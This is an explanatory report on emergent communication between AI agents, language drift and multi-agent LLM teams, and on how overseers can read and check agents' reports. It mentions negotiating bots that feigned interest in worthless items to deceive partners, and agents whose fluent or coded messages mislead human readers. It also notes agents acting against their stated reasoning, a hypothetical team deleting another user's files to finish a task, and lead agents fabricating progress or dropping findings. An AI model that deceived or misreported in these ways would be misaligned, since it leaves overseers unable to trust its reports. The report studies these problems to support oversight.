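With the penalty, English scores higher than the colours, as Critch and Krueger wanted. But the penalty does not distinguish an inspector that tells the truth from one that names the wrong server, because both write clear English and the team repairs the server either way.

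A small penalty for false messages would be enough to correct this, because the team gains nothing by naming the wrong server. But to find false messages, the person has to compare them with the logs, which takes much more work than reading them. When an agent reports on a week of work, or on something only it observed, she may have nothing to compare the report with.

When the inspector uses silence to mean A, as in the last row, the person has nothing to check half the time. A penalty on messages makes silence even more attractive whenever the person might misunderstand a good message.

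### The bots that drifted from English

Critch and Krueger could cite an existing experiment for their proposal to keep machine language close to human language. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs at Facebook to negotiate in English. Two negotiators have to divide five to seven books, hats and balls that both can see. Each has its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Unlike the server team, the two sides want different things.

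Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, letting it negotiate with another copy and rewarding it for the points it won. When both copies kept learning, their language moved away from English. To prevent this, Lewis and colleagues froze one copy, so that the learner always faced a partner that wrote like the people in the data. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they added one update that trained the learner to imitate people again.

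This largely worked. The trained negotiator scored 7.1 points on average against the imitator's 4.2. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts what people write, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. But freezing one agent means that only the other can adapt, so the pair loses much of what makes a team. Developers who want both agents to learn to work together would have to rely on the imitation alone.

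Bots that negotiated in readable English could still be misleading. They sometimes pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them, so that they could give it up later as a concession. A version that planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation also often opened with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues' explanation is that the model had learned that these words help to get an offer accepted, because in the human data they usually come just before the end of a negotiation.

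The experiment became famous in late July 2017, when newspapers and websites wrongly reported that Facebook had shut its bots down in alarm after they invented a secret language. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), the Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel spoke of an emergency. Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. He and his colleagues wanted bots that could talk to people, so they stopped the experiments in which the bots strayed from normal English, and they changed the training. Facebook had already described both this drift and the fix when it announced the research in June.

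Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, explained that the agents had no reward for sticking to English. He gave the example of an agent that repeats "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and then an intern at OpenAI, told The Register that such codes are very common because the agents' tasks are too limited to require anything like a language.

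### Fluent messages with the wrong meaning

When developers train a model on human text and then reward it only for completing a task, the model can gradually lose features of the language that the task doesn't require, a process researchers now call language drift.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee et al., 2019) studies language drift in a translation game. One agent translates a sentence into English, and another translates the English into a third language. The reward depends only on the final translation, but the meaning should be the same at every stage, so the researchers could check how the intermediate English had changed.

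They then added a language model's score to the reward, so that the agents were rewarded more for text that resembled ordinary English. This is close to the automatic judge that Critch and Krueger had in mind. It reduced the drift somewhat but did not preserve the meaning, and the agents began to overuse common grammatical words, to which such a model assigns high probability. Tying the English to pictures in addition to using the score worked better. It kept both the grammar and the meaning closest to the original, and the agents also did best at the task.

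An automatic judge can read every message, so the penalty in the server example would only have to exceed 0.2. But the agents learn to satisfy the judge. If it checks only whether the text looks like English, they can learn to write English-looking messages in which words lose their usual meanings, as Lee and colleagues found.

Lazaridou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, found the same weakness with image captions. They started with a model that had learned to describe pictures and then rewarded it for helping a listener. Without any constraint, its captions degenerated into phrases such as "it is camping camping". With a penalty for straying from the original model, it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is good English but wrong about the picture. They call the loss of grammar structural drift and measure it by the probability that a language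 model trained on ordinary text assigns to the caption. This measure detects the fault in "camping camping" but would probably miss the error in the sentence about Mike.

A caption that no longer fits the picture is a case of semantic drift. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, also describes pragmatic drift, in which speaker and listener adapt to each other until their messages mean something different to them than to a person. The inspector that writes "A is broken" when B is broken would be an extreme example. Someone who reads only the messages cannot detect this drift.

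Repeated copying may also help limit language drift. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues periodically copy the model to create a teacher and train the teacher to do the task better. The original model then learns by imitating examples of the teacher's output, and the cycle starts again. This reduced drift and improved task performance in a small signalling game and a translation game. The method doesn't require a separate judge of grammar or meaning, but it gives the person no way to check a particular message.

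### Messages that change nothing

Even an accurate message in plain English may have no effect on what the team does. Suppose the inspector always correctly names the broken server, but the operator ignores it and restarts A every time. The log would look exemplary, but the team's expected score would be only 3.8, less than the 5 it gets without any messages. Here the inspector would eventually learn to stop, because writing lowers the score, but where messages carry no penalty, useless ones can continue indefinitely.

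In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe and colleagues (2019) distinguish two conditions for communication, positive signalling and positive listening. Positive signalling means an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or is about to do. Positive listening means another agent behaves differently after receiving the message than it would have after a blank one. Lowe and colleagues showed that agents can learn positive signalling without positive listening. One possible cause is that the same network produces both the message and the action, which leaves traces of the action in the message that no agent uses.

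This undermines the natural approach of studying a team's language by looking for patterns in its messages. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) explains that the problem doesn't arise in simple signalling games, because agents can't succeed in them without communicating. In more complex tasks, where messages are helpful but not necessary, researchers must first check whether the agents use them at all. Lowe and colleagues do this by measuring causal influence, meaning how much a change in the message changes what the receiver does.

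For the server team, the test would be to give the operator "A is broken" in one run and "B is broken" in another, with everything else the same. If the operator restarts A both times, the message isn't affecting its choice. The test can also show how the operator interprets a message. If it restarts B on reading "A is broken", it interprets the words differently than we do, so the test would expose the reversed code that someone who only reads the log would miss.

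This makes the test for positive listening the most useful part of this research for an overseer, though it has practical limits. She needs a rerunnable copy of the receiving agent, and she needs to know which alternative messages to try. Knowing that is easy with two servers but much harder with long messages, where an agent may react to a detail nobody thought to change. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) also notes that positive listening is a fairly weak requirement and proposes stricter definitions.

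### What the field studies now

*Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications. Peters and colleagues name communication between agents and people, in something like natural language, as one of the field's fundamental goals. Researchers have moved on from simple games between two cooperating agents to noisy channels, adversaries, partly conflicting interests and social structure. They also study how agents might teach each other a language, and whether invented languages can help train models on human ones. Peters and colleagues found many measures of how good a language is, but said that researchers still had difficulty comparing their results. They spend much of the survey trying to organize those measures.

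Boldt and Mortensen asked what invented languages could be used for. They found many studies that make one aspect of an invented language more like human language, but none that tried to recreate human language as a whole, a goal they think may be impossible even in principle. This matters because most applications depend on some resemblance to human language. Their list of applications includes interacting with people and explaining machine learning models, but it has no separate heading for overseeing what machines tell each other.

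Work on languages that start from nothing has continued, for instance in *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), which concerns agents that forage together. These surveys and experiments offer ways to train agents so that their language stays closer to English, and ways to test whether a message has an effect. The training methods can't be used once the agents are trained, and an overseer can run the tests only if they are able to experiment on the agents. Neither the surveys nor the experiments offer a ready-made tool that would show an overseer what the agents are telling each other.

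Boldt and Mortensen's review excludes systems that learn language simply by training on human text, so it does not cover language models as such. Agents built from language models do not need to invent a language. Of all this research, the work on drift applies to them most directly. The joint training described in the previous section rewards such agents for the team's result, and Lee and colleagues found that English deteriorates under that kind of reward unless something else in the training prevents it.

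## Experiments on when a team of language-model agents beats a single one

Developers began building teams of language models in 2023. Most of these teams use the models without further training, unlike the pairs that Liu and colleagues trained to work together. The developer writes a prompt that gives each agent its job and decides which agents can message each other.

MetaGPT, from 2023, was one of the first teams of language-model agents. It gave agents the roles of staff in a software company and had them follow such a company's standard procedures. This was meant to stop mistakes from piling up, which can happen when models talk freely and one builds on something another made up. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies MetaGPT as an assembly line. AutoGen, also from 2023, is a general framework for creating agents and managing their conversations,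 so that programmers don't have to write new code for every group of agents they want to connect.

OpenAI's Swarm (2024) was a lightweight framework for letting one agent hand a job to another. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces experimental multi agent framework Swarm*, a triage assistant passes a question about the weather to a weather assistant. OpenAI called Swarm experimental and unsuitable for production. The OpenAI Agents SDK has replaced it, according to a copy of Swarm's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

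The commercial agent teams of 2025 and 2026 did jobs that were too slow for one agent or too large for it to keep track of at once. Anthropic's 2025 research system has several subagents search at the same time, and in 2026 one engineer used about fifty agent workflows to port the software project Bun.

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), an early survey, reported that teams had performed better than single agents on practical tasks. It also warned that coordination becomes harder and false information may spread as the number of agents grows. Early comparisons could not show how much the teamwork itself contributed, because the teams and the single agents often differed in prompts, tools or amount of computation.

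### Five ways to organise the work

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to remove those differences. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the table, a turn is one round of reasoning and response, and both figures are averages over all the tests.

| Structure | How it works | Turns per task | Tasks solved |
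|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A lead agent divides the task among three subagents and checks their results | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | As centralised, but the subagents can also message each other | 44.3 | 45.2% |

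The independent team is weaker than it needs to be because the final step doesn't compare the three answers or take a vote. Kim and colleagues designed it that way to see what parallel work achieves without error correction.

Kim and colleagues used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six tests covered financial analysis, web research, office work, crafting objects in the game Minecraft, fixing reported faults in real software, and jobs on a computer's command line. Four tests used all nine models in all five structures, giving 180 configurations. Anthropic had withdrawn one model by the time of the software and command-line tests, so they count 80 configurations there and 260 in total. Those two tests had only 20 tasks each, compared with 50 to 100 in the others.

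All structures had the same prompts and tools, and Kim and colleagues say they also matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write.) This left the single agent about 670 tokens for each of its seven turns and a hybrid team about 110 for each of its 44. A team therefore has to gain enough from dividing the work to make up for reasoning less on each turn.

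The budgets were probably not equal, though. The listed settings allow the single agent at most ten steps, while a centralised team can take 45, with three subagents each taking three steps in each of five rounds. Kim and colleagues also report that centralised teams achieved less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, although both solved about the same share of tasks. That can't be right if both used the same number of tokens, so the budget may have covered only some of the tokens. If the teams did have larger budgets, their losses are more convincing and their gains less so.

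### Where teams won and lost

On average, the teams did no better than a single agent, but their results differed greatly between tasks. The table gives changes relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 40% to 60% would appear as +50%.

| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
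| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

A question about a company merger shows why financial analysis suits a team. A single agent searched the news, then skimmed the company's official filings, and continued one step at a time without examining enough material. In a centralised team, one subagent researched news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations. The lead agent then combined their findings.

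A single agent making a diorite wall in Minecraft looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent had any substantial work to do. The others used up the budget on messages. Chen and colleagues had found a similar problem when they split file system work between an explorer and an editor.

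These results bear on the difficulties that Critch and Krueger expected in ARCHES from groups of systems whose choices affect one another. The teams did best on a task whose parts barely affect one another, since the analyst reading the filings can't do much to disrupt the one reading the news. Every team did worse than a single agent when each step depended on the last.

Whether a team helps also depends on the strength of the model. On the software faults, GPT-5 nano solved one task in 20 by itself and seven in 20 in a centralised or decentralised team. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14 by itself and between nine and 12 in the four kinds of team. With only 20 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points, but the difference in how teams affected the two models is too large to be only noise.

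Studies disagree on the best size for a team. Kim and colleagues conclude that once a team has more than three or four agents, each gets too little of a fixed budget to reason well. But when they varied team size in a smaller experiment, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents kept improving up to seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that around eight agents is the most efficient size for developing applications, but it measures efficiency by the tokens each agent uses, which is weak evidence of the application's quality.

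### How mistakes spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate cause, not counts of wrong answers. Differences in task failure rates are far smaller. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a factor of about 1.2.

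The order of the four structures is still plausible. In an independent team, no agent reads another's work before it becomes part of the answer, whereas a lead agent or an opponent in a debate can catch a mistake in time. Agents lost track of something already established in 24.1% of cases in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised ones and 8.3% in centralised ones. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the hybrid teams' higher rate to communication rules too complicated to carry out reliably.

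For someone who sees only the final answer, this is a reason to have a lead agent that checks the others. But the subagents' quality seems to matter more than the lead agent's. On the web research test, a weak lead agent with strong subagents did two to five percentage points better than a strong lead agent with weak subagents in all three model families.

### A rule for choosing a structure

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation to the 260 results. It predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success on the same task and several measures of coordination. They infer from it that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks.

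The threshold comes from two of the equation's twenty parameters. If *P* is the single agent's success, measured in standard deviations from the average, the fitted effect of a larger team is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*. This is zero when *P* is 0.17, or about 45% success. Above that, a larger team lowers the predicted score.

The evidence for this threshold is weaker than it looks. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 0.236 passes an ordinary significance test (p = 0.004, where *p* is the probability of an effect at least this large arising by chance) but fails once the test allows for the data coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because one coefficient passes the stricter test. But that coefficient shows only that scores are higher on tasks that single agents are already good at, not that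 adding agents helps less there. The office work is also an exception, since single agents solved 62.9% of it and debating teams still did slightly better. The rule held in 94% of the 16 cases that Kim and colleagues checked on the software and command-line tests.

They tested the whole equation by fitting it to four fifths of the configurations and predicting the rest. It scored 0.373 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. A much simpler equation, using only the model's ability and the number of tools and agents, scored 0.360, so the measures of coordination added almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions.

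Choosing the best of the five structures is easier than predicting a score. Kim and colleagues report that the equation gave the correct choice for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice. However, the equation had been fitted to other configurations from the same tests. When they left out a whole test, the equation did not predict success rates on it well.

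The equation also predicted poorly for new models. Kim and colleagues tried GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on the web research test. All three had the same score for general ability, so the equation made the same predictions for each and ranked the hybrid team first, at 56.0%. The hybrid teams scored 39%, 44% and 40%, and a centralised or decentralised team did better every time. With GPT-5.2, a developer who followed the equation would have chosen a team that did worse than a single agent, which scored 45%.

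### Why teams fail

Success rates don't explain what goes wrong inside a team, so Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, read traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did. The traces came from seven publicly available systems, including MetaGPT and AG2, a successor to AutoGen. Six of these systems failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks, though the tasks differed too much to rank the systems.

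The researchers first read more than 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and noted every kind of failure they found without starting from a fixed list. Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately to see whether they agreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The first five traces gave only 0.24, so they rewrote the definitions of the failures. The next two sets of five gave 0.92 and 0.84, averaging the reported 0.88. On two systems that were not used to write the definitions, agreement was 0.79.

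They identified fourteen kinds of failure in three categories. The shares come from the April 2025 version, which is based on just over 200 traces.

| Category | Share | Most common kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: faults in the team's design or instructions | 41.8% | Repeating finished steps (17.1%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.0%), not recognising that the task is finished (9.8%) |
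| Misalignment between agents: breakdowns while they work together | 36.9% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (14.0%), guessing instead of asking (11.7%), wandering off the task (7.2%) |
| Verification: poor checking of the result | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking too little (6.8%), checking wrongly (6.7%) |

OpenAI's o1 language model labelled most of the traces behind these shares. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.77, so small differences between the shares mean little. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* comes with a much larger set of over 1,600 annotated traces.

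In one trace, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username must be a phone number but didn't tell the supervisor, and the two kept trying the same login until the task failed. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, the kinds of failure that "coordination" brings to mind, together made up less than 2% of all failures. The two most common failures, repeating steps and acting against its own reasoning, can also happen when an agent works alone. The taxonomy covers only teams, so it can't show how many of the failures come from teamwork.

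Cemri and colleagues tried two ways of improving ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company. Describing the agents' roles more clearly raised its success rate by 9.4%. ChatDev already had agents that reviewed its code, but they mostly checked superficial things such as whether it would compile, and they had approved a chess program that allowed illegal moves. Adding a check against the program's overall purpose raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points. The underlying model, GPT-4o, and the user's request stayed the same, so the gains must have come from the design of the team. Even with these changes, ChatDev remained unreliable on familiar games such as chess and Sudoku.

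In later taxonomies, the list of failures seems to depend on how the team is set up. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that keep private information and serve different people. Its taxonomy has no counterpart to step repetition, the most common failure in the Berkeley traces, because repeating a step presupposes a process that the agents share. It adds new failures, such as an agent having an ability that nobody else on the team discovers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) focuses on failures in discussions between agents, but includes only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so the same lapses may be just as common in discussions that end in a right one.

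### Stronger models and fairer budgets

Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models would not be enough to fix these failures, since an organisation of capable people can also fail if it is badly designed. Some failures will probably disappear, however, because better models make fewer formatting mistakes. *MASLab* (2025) examined a team design called AgentVerse, running on a fairly small model, and found that more than half of its failures on two of three tests came from answers in the wrong format.

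Newer models leave less for a team to improve. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reran published team designs with Gemini 2.0 Flash in place of the older ChatGPT models, and the teams' advantage over a single agent shrank. Across seven sets of tasks, the teams also read between 4 and 220 times as many tokens as a single agent. Kim and colleagues list other sceptics, including the software company Cognition, which published the essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents" in 2025.

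*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) offers a theoretical reason to prefer a single agent. Multi-hop questions require finding several facts in a row, such as who directed a certain film and then where that person was born. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If an agent writes a message based on a document, the message can't contain more information about the answer than the document does, and it may contain less. A single agent that reads the document itself and makes perfect use of it therefore has at least as much information as a team that passes on summaries.

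Real models don't make perfect use of long documents, and Tran and Kiela predict that a team can catch up with a single agent if the agent uses its material poorly or the team uses more computation. They found that single agents matched or beat teams on multi-hop questions when both had the same number of thinking tokens. They also found faults in how some commercial models, particularly Gemini 2.5, enforce token limits, and these faults can make teams look better than they are. Kim and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 models among others, which makes their unclear accounting more of a concern.

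Some newer models still do better in teams. In Kim and colleagues' web research test, the best team raised Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%, much larger gains than the older models had shown on average. GPT-5.2 rose only from 45% to 48%. A stronger model may reduce the need for a team on one task and make a good team possible on another. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, also found that stronger models brought inconsistent gains and that how a run unfolded mattered more. These comparisons don't include the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models still benefit from teams.

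### Regularities in place of a theory

ARCHES called for designers to be able to work out in advance which ways of coordinating would serve a goal. The experiments help somewhat. They give designers good reason to try a lead agent with subagents in a tool for financial research, and to avoid that structure when automating a strict sequence of steps. But the fitted equation is a poor substitute for a theory, since it predicted the wrong structure for the next three models. It represents communication mainly by the number of messages per turn, regardless of their content, and it doesn't account for norms.

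*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to Critch and Krueger's question by examining whether a team's specification is enough to predict how it will fail. In one case, agents that criticised each other's forecasts argued down a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence settled on a confident forecast because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had real evidence. The paper cautiously concludes that prediction "appears feasible at the resolution of this experiment", and illustrates this with only three cases.

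Tran and Kiela's argument comes closest to a theory, because they start from a theorem, state their main assumption and predict what happens when it fails. But the argument covers only performance, not safety.

Task success is a poor guide to safety. Kim and colleagues count the tasks a team solves, and Cemri and colleagues define a failure as not achieving the task's objective. A team that finished its task by deleting another user's files to make room would count as successful in both studies. The unexpectedly good coordination that worried Critch and Krueger would tend to raise the success rate, so it would not show up as a problem in either study.

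Measuring harm directly would help, but it wouldn't guarantee safety. If a team completes 300 test tasks without doing any damage, it could still do damage in up to about 1% of tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day could then have about 100 harmful runs a day. Even the 1% limit holds only while the tasks, the models and the team's structure stay the same, and developers replace their models every few months.

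## A lead agent and its subagents: Anthropic's research system of 2025

Someone who gives a task to an agent team usually gets back one report, written by the lead agent. Direction 16 of ARCHES, interpretable hierarchical reporting, is about making such reports good enough for overseeing a team. Critch and Krueger proposed AI systems built for "middle management", which would review the work of the systems below them and write reports and questions for people or other AI systems.

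The chief executive in their example reads her managers' summaries and can ask about reports from further down the company. The managers leave a limited number of decisions to her, and each manager deals with the employees below in much the same way.

Critch and Krueger liked hierarchies because each extra level multiplies the work one person can oversee. They feared that unless reports were easy to produce, businesses and governments would have to either slow down profitable automated trade so that people could document it or let it run with little oversight, and that some would choose the latter. They also suggested requiring teams of AI systems to keep records of their communications for people to inspect, like a company's paper trail.

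As a first experiment, ARCHES proposed letting a subagent learn which features of its work to report, then using human feedback and language parsers to make the reports readable. But it said it was "unclear how to ensure such reports would reflect reality" instead of offering "rationalizations", accounts that sound reasonable but do not describe what happened. It also noted that a hierarchy can suppress bad news even when everyone in it means well, for example when people are uncomfortable talking about rare catastrophes and their worries never reach the top.

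### One query from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent team that answers research questions by searching the web and the user's documents. In one test, Anthropic asked it to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

The lead agent first plans how to divide the question and saves the plan in an external memory, because the system cuts off the lead agent's context (the text it can see) at 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, typically three to five at a time. For the question about board members, it might give each subagent a different group of companies.

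Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its part of the task. Early lead agents wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent investigated the 2021 car industry chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The subagents search in parallel, each with its own context. After each result, a subagent identifies what is still missing and adjusts its next search. When it finishes, it sends the lead agent a summary of its findings instead of everything it has read. In the June 2025 version, the lead agent waited while a group of subagents worked and could not redirect them. The subagents also could not coordinate with one another.

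After the subagents return their findings, the lead agent decides whether to create more subagents or finish. A separate CitationAgent then goes through the report and the documents to find the passages that support each claim. The user receives the report with these citations.

The citations provide some of what Direction 16 calls for, because a user can follow a director's name back to the page it came from. But they only help her check what is in the report. If a subagent gave up on one company's board, the citations wouldn't show her that those names are missing. They also link to web pages, not to the agents' work, so she can't see which searches failed or which conflicting sources an agent discarded. Anthropic describes no way for her to question a subagent.

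The system records its agents' work, mainly for developers. When users complained that the agents had missed obvious information, Anthropic added full tracing to find out why. It also monitors patterns in the agents' decisions, but not the contents of individual conversations, to protect users' privacy.

### What Anthropic measured

A team with a Claude Opus 4 lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. The company does not give the underlying scores, so the improvement could be from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

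A team also typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. By Anthropic's count, a single agent uses about four times as many as a chat, and a team about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

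The gain therefore doesn't show how much dividing the work contributed. Tran and Kiela tried to isolate that contribution by giving teams and single agents equal budgets. The gain may still matter to a user, since a single agent's context eventually fills up and a team is a practical way to use more tokens.

Anthropic reported that its early agents created 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted each other with too many updates. Human testers noticed that the agents chose content farms, websites written to rank highly in search engines, over academic papers. The company fixed many of these problems by rewriting the prompts. It told the lead agent, for example, to use one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten subagents only for complex research.

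Anthropic scored answers automatically with a language model that judged their accuracy, citations, completeness and sources, and whether the agents had used tools efficiently. Even a good score on all five is weak evidence that the lead agent reported its subagents' findings faithfully. If a subagent warned that two sources disagreed and the lead agent picked the right one without mentioning the dispute, the answer could still get full marks.

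### Microsoft's ledgers

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier team of agents from Microsoft. Its lead agent, called the Orchestrator, keeps written records of the work and directs four other agents. One browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it.

The Orchestrator starts a task ledger that lists the facts it has been given or verified, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, and its educated guesses. It then adds a plan. Before each step, it fills in a progress ledger, which records whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next and what that agent should do. If the team stalls more than twice, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and revises the plan. The agents then start again with empty contexts. At the end, the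 Orchestrator reviews the transcript and the ledger and gives an answer or its best guess.

Using 2024 models, the team of agents solved 38% of the test questions in GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants on which people score 92%. On GAIA's practice questions, performance fell by 31% without the full ledgers. For that comparison, Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simple agent that only chose which agent acted next. This also removed the planning, the check for repetition and the explicit instructions, so the loss of the ledgers alone may account for much less than the full drop.

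The task ledger separates what the team has verified from what it has guessed, which a polished final answer can obscure. This would be valuable in a report to a person, but the Orchestrator writes the ledger for its own use. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a later Microsoft system, the Orchestrator agrees on the plan with the user before the work begins and needs her approval to change it. This gives her more say over the plan, but not necessarily a better account of the work the team has done.

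*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a stricter ledger for agents that do mathematical research. Each entry has a number, a task, an owner and a status, and software checks that the entries are complete and consistent. This is meant to stop agents from using vague language to fabricate progress. It makes claims of progress more definite, but an unfinished task marked as finished could still pass the check.

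### Cognition's case against teams

The day before Anthropic published its account, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had advised developers against building teams of agents. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines a lead agent building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. It asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird the player can move up and down. The first misunderstands and builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the lead agent has to combine them.

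Yan's first principle is to share full traces between agents, not just individual messages, because a message may leave out something that affects how to interpret the task. His second is that actions carry implicit decisions. Even if both subagents know the whole request, they may choose different visual styles because neither can see what the other is doing. He recommends a single agent that does everything in sequence. For very long tasks, he would add a model that compresses the history into its key details and decisions, though he says this compression is hard to get right.

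*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) describes a session that September in which the case against agent teams included a comparison with the game of telephone, where a whispered message changes as it passes along a line of people. Anthropic had made the same comparison in June. Its remedy was to let subagents save their work in files and send the lead agent only a reference, so that code or data would not have to be retold.

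The two companies disagreed less than the title of Yan's essay suggests. Anthropic said that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research did, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan did not object to Claude Code, a coding tool whose subagents usually answered questions rather than writing code. Agents can read side by side without damaging each other's work, but they may make incompatible choices when they write.

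By April 2026, Cognition was selling teams of its own. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that teams work as long as only one agent writes and the others contribute advice or criticism. In one arrangement, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes. Cognition classes about 58% of these bugs as severe. The reviewer does best if it starts with no shared context, an exception to Yan's first principle. He thinks a model notices more when its context is short, and that a reviewer without the user's instructions is freer to question them. Such a reviewer is useful for oversight because it examines the code itself rather than the coding agent's account of it.

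Devin can also act as a manager that divides a larger task among "child" Devins. Yan says that the managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they did not know well, and that agents acted as if their children had information they had never been given. By default, the children also did not send back messages for the manager to pass to the others. Cognition has worked on all of these problems but has not finished. Yan describes those that remain as problems of communication, including how a child can report a discovery that should change what the other children are doing.

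Anthropic has since tried larger coding projects. Yan mentions its C compiler, a program of about 100,000 lines, as one of several demonstrations that used many agents. He points out that these projects have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

### The arithmetic of hierarchy

Suppose a person has seven managers, each manager has seven deputies, and each deputy has seven workers, all of them AI agents. She oversees 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 workers but reads only seven reports.

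When one worker discovers a vital fact, it reaches her only if the worker, the deputy and the manager each include it in their reports. If each does so 90% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, she learns it 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. The table also shows the result for reports that are 99% reliable.

| Levels below the person | Workers | Fact reaches her at 90% per report | At 99% per report |
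|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 49 | 81% | 98% |
| 3 | 343 | 73% | 97% |
| 4 | 2,401 | 66% | 96% |

This result is fairly favourable for hierarchies, since an extra level gives her seven times as many workers and loses only a tenth of the facts that would otherwise have reached her. Missing one fact in four may be acceptable when the facts are suppliers' addresses, but it could be disastrous when they are discoveries that an agent has been deleting customers' data.

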